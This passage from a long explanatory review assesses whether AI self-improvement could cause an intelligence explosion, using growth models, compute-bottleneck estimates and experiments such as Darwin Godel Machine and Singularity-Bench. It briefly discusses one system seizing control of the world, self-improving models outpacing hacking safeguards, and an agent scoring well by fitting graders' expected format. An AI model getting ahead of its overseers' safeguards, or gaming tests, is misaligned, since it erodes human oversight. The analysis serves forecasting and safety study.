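François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, criticized the idea of intelligence behind these arguments in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence always depends on its surroundings. A human brain works well in a human body and, as Grace later argued, owes most of its power to the society around it. On this view, its surroundings would soon limit a better brain. Chollet also argued that science already improves its own tools, yet advances at a roughly steady rate even though the effort put into it has grown enormously.

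Some of Chalmers's commentators had made similar points about bodies and culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the whole environment. Even that may be unnecessary for AI research, because much of the work takes place on computers and an AGI would start with access to most of the published literature. Chollet's argument still holds for things an AGI couldn't get by thinking, such as more chips and the results of slow experiments.

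The software engineer Ramez Naam made the argument about institutions in 2010, using Intel as his example. Vinding quotes him at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel's engineers design chips using computers, and faster chips let those computers run more detailed simulations and take over more of the design work on the next chip. In Naam's sense, Intel was already a superhuman intelligence that improved itself. Yet its growth slowed as it became larger, as did Google's.

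Vinding adds that even the largest companies depend on the rest of the economy. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly started writing software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy. Whether intelligence could grow explosively would then depend on whether the whole economy could.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* uses an invented manufacturer to explain why such loops often fade. The company spends $10 million a year on production and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the cost. The savings come too slowly to fund the next improvement in time to start an explosion.

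Education is another feedback loop that hasn't led to an explosion. After Chalmers gave a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience applied Good's argument to teaching. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain limits how much any pupil can learn.

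These examples refute the idea that self-improvement always leads to an explosion. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because none of these loops improves the minds doing the work. Better chips gave Intel's engineers better tools but didn't make the engineers more intelligent or easier to train. Better teaching doesn't give the pupil a better brain. With AGI, each improvement could make the AI researcher more capable or cheaper to copy. Factories and power stations would still be outside the loop at first, as they were for Intel.

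Intel's record is also less reassuring than Naam suggests. Using chips to design better chips never led to an explosion, but it helped multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 33 million in fifty years. A similar loop in AI could change the world a great deal without becoming an explosion.

### What survives without an extreme takeoff

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* defends a much smaller claim than Good's or Bostrom's. It accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could change what language models and similar systems can do, within a short time and in ways that matter for safety.

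This version avoids most of Thorstad's criticism, which concerns much longer growth. He says diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

The smaller claim also needs much weaker premises. The extension premise only has to hold for a modest distance past the human level, which is its most plausible form. The argument can use many copies of an AGI that matches professional researchers instead of Good's machine that surpasses everyone. The amplification premise fails as an argument for superintelligence because nobody has shown that the proportionality thesis holds for dozens of generations, but the premise may hold for the first few.

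Even a loop that fades can produce rapid change early. If gains start at 10% and halve with each step, the first three steps provide more than four-fifths of the total improvement. Suppose a company spends six months testing how well a model can break into computers and building safeguards to match. If copies of the model design three successors in that time, the safeguards will be out of date before they are ready, even if the loop stops soon afterwards.

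Conitzer describes a wide range of possible outcomes. Self-improvement might stall after making AI somewhat better, or it might produce a "supercharged" version of present systems that hacks computers and proves theorems far more easily. He also imagines more extreme outcomes, in which AI builds and runs its own factories or thinks in ways people can't follow at all. The smaller claim requires only something like the supercharged version. Conitzer knows of no good way to predict the outcome if self-improvement really takes off.

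Giving up the extreme scenarios also weakens the usual argument that one system would take control of the world. Thorstad points out that slower progress gives competitors time to catch up and people time to learn and react. A short burst of self-improvement would give them less time than ordinary research does, but more than an explosion that is over in days. The amount of time depends on how long each generation takes and how many generations pass before the gains run out.

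## When the self-improvement loop speeds up and when it fades

Each improvement in AI adds to the effort available for finding the next one but also uses up one of the easier discoveries. Claim D, that self-improvement would accelerate and go far, depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two that gives an exact condition for acceleration.

### A laboratory staffed by AGIs

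In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) introduce the problem with an imaginary laboratory. It starts with one AGI, which writes one research paper a month. The laboratory never buys another computer, but its papers make AGIs need less computing power, so the same computers can run more of them. After two months, the first two papers have doubled efficiency, and the laboratory can run a second AGI.

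Suppose the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress continues but keeps slowing. Now suppose instead the next doubling requires only three papers and the one after that four and a half. Two AGIs finish the three papers in a month and a half, and four AGIs finish the next batch in about five weeks. Each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total time never reaches eight months, however many doublings there are.

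Discoveries get harder in both versions, so a sceptic can't show that the loop will fade just by showing that ideas are getting harder to find. The loop fades only if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last. If each takes exactly twice as much, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published a general model of research in 1995:

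dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how much work the software gets out of a given amount of computing power. Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 74% if λ is 0.8. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve by about a third if β is 0.6, and by half if β is 1.

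As long as people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Percentage growth then slows down unless companies keep hiring, as chip companies did to sustain Moore's law. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power used for research, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L and holding C fixed gives:

dA/dt = k × A^q, where q = 1 + λ − β

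Here k combines the constants. Percentage growth accelerates if q is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. The returns to research, r, are λ ÷ β, so r is greater than 1 in exactly the same cases. Ord uses r for the exponent called q here. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but the same value of r generally means a different strength of loop under each.

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−q) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that λ is 0.8. If β is 0.6, then q is 1.2 and r is about 1.33. Each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. Adding up all the doublings gives:

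6 ÷ (1 − 0.87) ≈ 46 months

In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after about 46 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. If β is 1 instead, q and r are both 0.8, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

| | q = 0.8 | q = 1 | q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency after 1 year | 3.7 times the start | 4 times | 4.5 times |
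| Efficiency after 3 years | 24 times | 64 times | 1,800 times |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

After one year, the accelerating loop is ahead of the fading loop by only about a fifth, a gap that a rough measurement of efficiency could easily miss. After three years, it is far ahead. Anyone who waits for clear evidence of acceleration in A itself may therefore get it late.

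A fading loop can also be fast at first. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but efficiency rises about thirtyfold within a year. They compare this with the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better chips, but this growth would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

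Ord points out that a model can describe part of a process well and then fail, as exponential growth describes a population until it runs short of food. The infinite value at month 46 therefore doesn't have to be taken literally. Claim D depends on how far efficiency rises before the model stops applying, and the equation doesn't include the limits that would determine this.

### Estimates of the returns to research

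Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates for several fields, all but the last from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
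| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training such systems doubled about every nine months, while the number of researchers also grew. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with a value below 1, at which the loop fades. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder, because it comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

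They then raise these figures, because efficiency estimates leave out two kinds of progress. Counting improvements that developers make after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and counting new abilities might raise it by another factor of two. This makes their best guess for r between 1 and 4. Finally, they lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because historical progress depended on growing computing power, which a loop driven only by software would not have.

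That last range covers very different futures. If researchers never duplicated work, each doubling would take twice as long as the last at r = 0.5, but only about 0.7 times as long at r = 2. The adjustments are larger than the gap between the image recognition estimate and the threshold, and they rest more on judgement than on data. Eth and Davidson conclude that acceleration is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene. That is a fair reading of their range, but someone who distrusted the upward adjustments could expect the loop to fade, given the same data.

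Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), reach a more cautious conclusion from estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges extend below it, and the measures of research effort and progress are very imperfect. A count of researchers, for example, doesn't measure changes in their average ability. The same uncertainty applies to the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 that GovAI's paper cites.

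Eth and Davidson expect r to fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware can do. They see no reason to think that this limit lies just above the first AGI, since training an AGI will probably take far more computation than a person's brain performs while growing up. If so, the software has room to improve, but nobody knows how far it would improve before r fell below 1.

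### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. In a loop driven only by software, ever more AI researchers would share the same computers. The loop might keep accelerating if they could make progress by thinking harder and choosing their experiments better, but if every idea needed a large experiment, most of them would spend their time waiting for computers.

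The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine research computing K and labour L into total research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The number γ (gamma) is the weight on computing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but computing doesn't, with equal weights on the two.

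| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2.0 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing are complements, like drivers and lorries, so adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The closer σ is to 1, the higher the ceiling. When σ is 0.5, for example, even a million times as much labour only doubles research effort. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can make up for the missing computing.

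The condition for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, λ still only has to be greater than β. If σ is 1, (1−γ) × λ has to be greater than β. In the accelerating case worked out above, with λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, the loop would stop accelerating once the weight on computing reached a quarter. If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

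To estimate σ, they studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and computing from 2014 to 2024. The data consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the companies' response should show how easily they could replace researchers with computing.

Their main calculation gives σ = 2.58, which would let the loop accelerate if λ is greater than β. An alternative calculation gives σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

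The two calculations give different results because they measure computing differently. In both, wages fell as a share of spending. The main calculation counts units of computing, which became cheaper. Buyers who spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper are using it in place of something else, so computing and labour look like substitutes. The alternative counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive apparently can't do without it, so experiments and labour look like complements.

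Neither calculation can settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A wrong fraction would matter little if the true one had stayed constant. If it changed, both estimates could be wrong, particularly the one based on large experiments, because the assumption fixes how many such experiments a company could run.

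Much therefore depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They infer that AI researchers might learn most of what they need from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion. If a laboratory can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size, it can run a thousand times as many, but that number still doesn't grow with its AI workforce. To escape the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

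Eth and Davidson also argue that better software lets researchers run experiments with less compute. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu's alternative calculation implies that this wouldn't help, because the same improvements would go into the largest models too, and experiments would have to grow with them. Eth and Davidson's argument works only if researchers can still learn something about large models from small ones.

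Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that improvements in AI methods have helped large models much more than small ones. If better methods need ever larger models to be useful, capability will level off once computing power stops growing, even if the methods keep improving. But the pattern could also have arisen because companies expected more chips every year and so had good reason to develop methods that suited bigger models. They might have found different methods if their computing power had been fixed.

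People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between AI doing more research with each unit of computing and AI taking over tasks that only people could do before. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so AI that only becomes more efficient cannot make up for a shortage of people in the remaining human tasks. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep reducing the share of work that needs a human.

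### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equation dA/dt = kA^q assumes that each small gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a gain can't speed up the search until somebody has trained a new model, tested it and put it to use. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed how much it matters.

If every generation takes two months, any period contains a finite number of generations. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by a particular date. It can still grow faster than any exponential. For example, if the gain in each generation were the square of the current level, the number of digits in A would roughly double each generation.

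The earlier case with q = 1.2 shows the effect. Suppose the same equation sets the gain in each generation, but the gain arrives only at the end of two months. The singularity disappears, but efficiency still grows very quickly. At month 46, when the original model predicts infinite efficiency, it is about 3,300 times its starting level. At month 60, it is nearly six million times the starting level, and the percentage gain per generation is still rising.

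Ord proves that efficiency becomes infinite in finite time, a singularity, only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period, and the gains must add up to infinity. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and gains that shrink as 1/n are enough to produce a singularity.

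Yudkowsky's argument about ever faster computers satisfies both conditions by assuming that the time for each doubling can shrink towards zero. Research then speeds up until infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Eth and Davidson suggest that each training run could similarly be shorter than the last. If better methods made training 30 times as efficient, developers could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. Ord replies that such savings would eventually reach a limit. Some changes, such as rewriting the instructions that surround a model, take only seconds but affect a small part of what makes AI good at research, while others, such as building new chip factories, take years.

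Ord thinks a floor on generation time would make progress go through several phases. It starts at the exponential rate human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over and generation times fall, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress continues at a much higher exponential rate, then levels off. This assumes that each generation improves A by a constant percentage, which may be too generous if ideas get harder to find.

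Ord's result weakens the most extreme version of claim D but not the more moderate ones. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. He therefore suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, since the length of a training run is easier to measure than the exponent in an equation.

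### What A leaves out

In the models above, A measures efficiency. When A doubles, the laboratory gets twice as many AGIs of the same ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and says it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a lower bound, because the AGIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent whenever that was more useful. The amount of labour is a fair measure for claim B, which is about numbers and speed. Claim D also requires that the extra labour lead to greater capability.

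Measuring capability directly brings back the problem of scale seen in chess ratings, since growth can be faster than exponential on one scale and slower on another. Ord finds that singularities depend less on the choice of scale, because if a measure goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. This doesn't hold when one measure can grow without limit and the other can't. For example, efficiency might become unlimited while performance on tasks whose answers are hard to check levelled off.

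He also warns against reading too much into short periods of data. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the simplest models, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, but this pattern could continue forever without one. Measurements over a limited range are still evidence about whether the loop is strengthening, but predicting how the process ends requires further assumptions about its mathematical form.

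### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking a narrower question. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it needs no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, and they work out how much a more capable model has to help research for this to happen.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Their condition is a product of three numbers:

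return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better software > 1

The return to research has the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. They take each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency to add 6.5 ECI points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. This figure comes from the relationship between ECI scores and the amount of computing used in training, assuming that better software has the same effect as more chips.

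They had almost no direct evidence on the remaining number, so they calculated what it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point increases research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the loop's actual strength using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If AI had no effect on productivity at the beginning and a fourfold effect at the end, each point added about 9% to productivity. Doubling software efficiency would then increase research effort by a little under half, short of the doubling the loop requires.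 The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably even weaker.

The conclusion that it was too weak is less secure than the arithmetic suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and the threshold moves a great deal with them:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Research effort needed per ECI point |
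|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, which Anson Ho published for Epoch in 2026, covers all software improvements, not just those in initial training. If it is right and other inputs stay the same, even 9% would be enough.

The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the effect has been increasing. They say that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. If, for example, the first eight of the 16 points made engineers only 20% more productive, the last eight must have multiplied their productivity by 3.3 to reach a factor of four, which is 15% per point and exactly at the threshold.

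But the loop might reach the threshold without staying above it. Suppose a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for that part, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. The likely result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other part too. Progress might also speed up only in narrow abilities where a computer can check the results, such as optimising code, while broader and more valuable abilities improve at their old pace.

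Their calculation also leaves out the extra revenue that more capable AI earns, which pays for chips and data that improve the next model. Including this revenue makes acceleration easier to achieve. If each ECI point really added 9% to research effort, software alone would provide a little over half of the loop strength required for acceleration, and investment would have to supply the rest. Cunningham and colleagues expect these economic loops to be slower, since they involve building data centres and finding customers.

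In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post of September 2026, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply about 1.8 times. Naam adds that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The assumed effect on productivity could account for much of this gap. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace the fourfold one in their formula, the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. All of these productivity figures are workers' own estimates, and people can be badly wrong about how much time a tool saves them.

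*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay, lists Naam's other reasons for doubt, including that each step of progress takes more resources than the last. It also describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But it only means that β is above zero, and the loop still accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

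Where these studies agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share data and authors. Eth and Davidson, Whitfill and Wu, and Cunningham and colleagues all use Epoch's figures. Whitfill and Wu are also among Cunningham's co-authors. An error in Epoch's estimates of software progress could therefore affect several results.

All of them also used data from before November 2026, when METR reported how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's progress. Eth and Davidson's estimate for image recognition covers 2012 to 2022, and Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues' paper is dated 15 September 2026, but METR's *Notes* had already published a summary of the work on 22 July. The paper's figure for software progress comes from a 2024 study, its staffing figures end in 2025, and its fourfold productivity estimate dates from April 2026.

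Some of these inputs were already changing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues knew this but kept the older growth rate for research effort, partly because they didn't know how much of that computing the tools used. They also had no figures recent enough to tell how the threshold had changed. If research effort is now growing much faster than software efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%. If software efficiency has sped up as well, the threshold could be lower.

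## Experiments in which AI systems build or improve AI systems

The mathematics of the feedback loop assumes that AI can do useful research on AI. Researchers can test this on a small scale by giving an AI system the job of improving another AI system, or itself, and measuring the result. People call several very different achievements "self-improvement", so it helps to sort the experiments into four levels:

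1. The AI improves the software around a fixed model.
2. The AI improves one component of the training or computing behind a model.
3. The AI builds a whole successor.
4. The AI builds a successor that is better at making the next one.

Only level 4, when repeated, is recursive self-improvement in the full sense. An AI at level 3 whose successor surpassed it would be an example of claim C, that AGI would design better successors. Claim D, that the process would accelerate and go far, requires level 4 over many rounds.

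OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on an "RSI Index" (short for recursive self-improvement), compared with 41.7% for its predecessor. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese explainer, points out that the index measures how well a model can take part in AI development, for example by finding faults in research systems. Despite its name, the index doesn't measure whether an improved model is better at making the next improvement.

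### Rewriting the software around a fixed model

A language model's harness is the software around it, which gives it tools, shows it files and determines when its work is finished. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the best-known experiment at level 1, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues let AI agents rewrite their own harnesses, while the language models inside them stayed the same. They started with one coding agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposed a change and edited its own code to make it. If the new agent could still edit code, it joined the archive and could be picked in a later round.

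*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) reviews the published results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, the first agent solved 20% of the tasks and the best later one solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some changes were simple, such as viewing only the relevant lines of a file. Others made the agent write several solutions and choose among them.

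Part of a gain like this can be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate the size of this effect in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Suppose an agent tries 99 changes that make no difference and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If chance moves the scores by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the agent would keep about four of the changes and report a gain of 5 points.

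The Polyglot results show signs of this. The first agent scored 14% on both the 50 tasks used during evolution and the full test. The best agent scored 38% on those 50 tasks but 30.7% on the full test, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The remaining gain is too large to dismiss, and some of it carried over to other work. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot without having evolved on it. The best agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well, scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench.

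The researchers also ran a version in which the agent that made the changes stayed the same. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% when that agent could change too. The difference is suggestive evidence for level 4, but the two runs produced different agents along the way, and the full version may have reached designs that were easier to improve. People also supplied the first agent, the tests and the rules for choosing parents, and the system could not change those rules.

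AIDE², a 2026 system with a similar division of labour, achieved a solid result at level 1. One agent rewrites the harness of a research agent and keeps the changes that pass tests set aside for the purpose, according to a summary in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026). Huxiu reports that the system ran unattended for eight days and kept seven successive versions, which also did better on unfamiliar tasks.

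### Changing the model itself

At level 2, an AI system changes a model's training or its weights, the numbers set during training. A system called A-Evolve-Training tried different ways of training a language model with 30 billion parameters and used each result to plan the next experiment. After four cycles, the model's test scores had risen slightly. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* quotes an objection from Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London. He notes that systems have improved through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that does its own research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

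An AI can also edit a model's weights directly. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Omar Khattab and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra had changed 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The gain is large, but Astra is a very strong model and the one it edited was very weak, so the result is little evidence that Astra could improve a model as good as itself.

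### Building the parts of a new AI system

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering most of the work of producing a new AI agent. The researchers tested 11 agents, built from seven leading models, on six engineering jobs. Each agent started from minimal code and worked for 4 to 12 hours without internet access. The researchers compared its work with a published recipe or mature software on the same chips.

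| Job | Human-built reference | Reference's score | Score of Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents that beat the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch (error in predicting text; lower is better) | OLMo 2 | 14.17 | 12.77 | 4 |
| Prepare a model for a fixed final stage of training (accuracy afterwards) | PRISM | 17.5% | 31.9% | 3 |
| Train a model by trial and error to write software (tasks solved) | Miles | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0 |
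| Run a large model efficiently (simulated income per chip-hour) | SGLang | $8.18 | $11.52 | 2 |
| Write a harness for a coding agent (score out of 1) | Claude Code | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models (score out of 1) | Nvidia Dynamo | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 |

Opus 5.5 beat the human-built reference on five of six jobs and roughly tied on the other, for about $425 in model fees. No other agent came close across all six. On an index where the references average 1, Opus 5.5 scored 1.25 and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the 11 agents scored zero on running a large model.

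The references are easier to beat than they may appear. Large teams developed them over years, but nobody gave human experts the same 12 hours to adapt them to these jobs. For example, training usually works better if the adjustments to the model start shrinking well before the end. The OLMo 2 run shrank them only over the last 1.3% of training, while Opus 5.5 did so over the last 40%. An expert who knew the deadline would probably have done the same as Opus 5.5. Still, Opus 5.5 got its better result with half the computing power, and it had to write much of the software itself.

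More than half of Opus 5.5's lead on the index comes from one job, preparing a model for the final stage of training. Opus 5.5 won that job by teaching the model to finish its reasoning within the length limit and to answer in the format the graders expected. This is competent engineering, but it is weak evidence of deeper ability. On the hard science questions in this job, every agent's model scored no better than chance.

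A single run can also be misleading. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the fourth job at different levels of reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 per chip-hour at medium effort but only $7.31 at high effort, below the reference. The high-effort run missed one important technique and stopped after about seven hours.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more workers help, which matters for the argument that copies of an AGI could take over AI research. They required each main agent to delegate at least five tasks to assistants. With delegation, Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol fell from $9.70 to $2.09. Opus 5.5 gave a chip to each assistant that wrote and tested code. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all the chips and assigned small repairs to the existing program, although it had replaced that program entirely when working alone. Both models' fees rose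 by more than 60%. Extra copies are therefore useful only if somebody divides the work well, and at least one leading model did this badly.

Most of these jobs belong at level 1 or 2. Training a language model from scratch is a small-scale version of level 3, since the result is a complete new model. But the models built by the best agents had little more than a billion parameters, compared with 320 billion for the model in the fourth job, and were far less capable than the agents that built them. Conitzer's home-made language model had the same limitation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may have the skills needed for the singularity, which they define as the point where agents can take full charge of AI development, but they concede that their tasks are smaller than real recursive self-improvement would require. Skill on a small model may not carry over to a training run that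 occupies a whole data centre, where a mistake can waste months of computing.

### Testing whether the improver has improved

Level 4 requires its own test, because rising scores can't show that a system has become better at making improvements. Suppose any improver, old or new, can raise system X's score by one point and system Y's by eight. If the old improver works on X and the new one on Y, the new one will look eight times as good even though the two are equally able. A real advance in the improver can also go unnoticed, because gains shrink as a system nears the top of a test.

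Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test. Researchers give the earlier and later improvers copies of the same starting system and the same budget, then compare the systems they produce.

Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of systems that their developers called recursively self-improving. In 26 of them, the developers claimed to have produced a better improver, but only four of those 26 included a swap test, in which the earlier and later improvers work on the same starting system with equal budgets. Three of the four found that the later improver was better, and the fourth had mixed results. In the clearest case, MetaRSI, the original improver raised the starting system's score by 4.9 points and the updated one by 7.2. AIDE²'s developers called their own comparison of improvers inconclusive.

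The audit covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, so it misses work under other names and anything companies keep private. An AI assistant did the first round of classification and made many mistakes. When its answers differed from a human's on a sample of 30 studies, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The count of swap tests is more reliable because an independent coder checked every comparison of improvers.

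MetaRSI shows that level 4 is possible for one step on a limited task. Claim D requires the step to be repeated, and two other teams came closer to that by comparing improvers from several successive rounds. Both found that later improvers did better, but neither stated that the budgets were equal. Wen's (2026) survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly concludes that existing systems can improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

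Even a series of successful swap tests would not settle claim D. A swap test measures how much better the improver has become, but the loop also depends on how much harder the next improvement is. MetaRSI's updated improver raised the original system's score by 7.2 points. It might add only two points to a system it had already improved, and the loop would then fade even though the improver had passed the test.

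### Training on self-generated data

In the simplest loop, a model would write the training data for its successor. Zenil and colleagues warn that this risks model collapse. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Dohmatob and others in which even a tiny share of machine-written data could stop larger training sets from improving a model.

That result sounds fatal for self-improvement, since nearly all new training data now involves AI in some way. But Zenil and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on how developers use the data. Models that also keep the original data can behave very differently from those that train only on the latest generation's output. A simple formula shows how much outside information the process needs:

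remaining error = original error × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αₜ)

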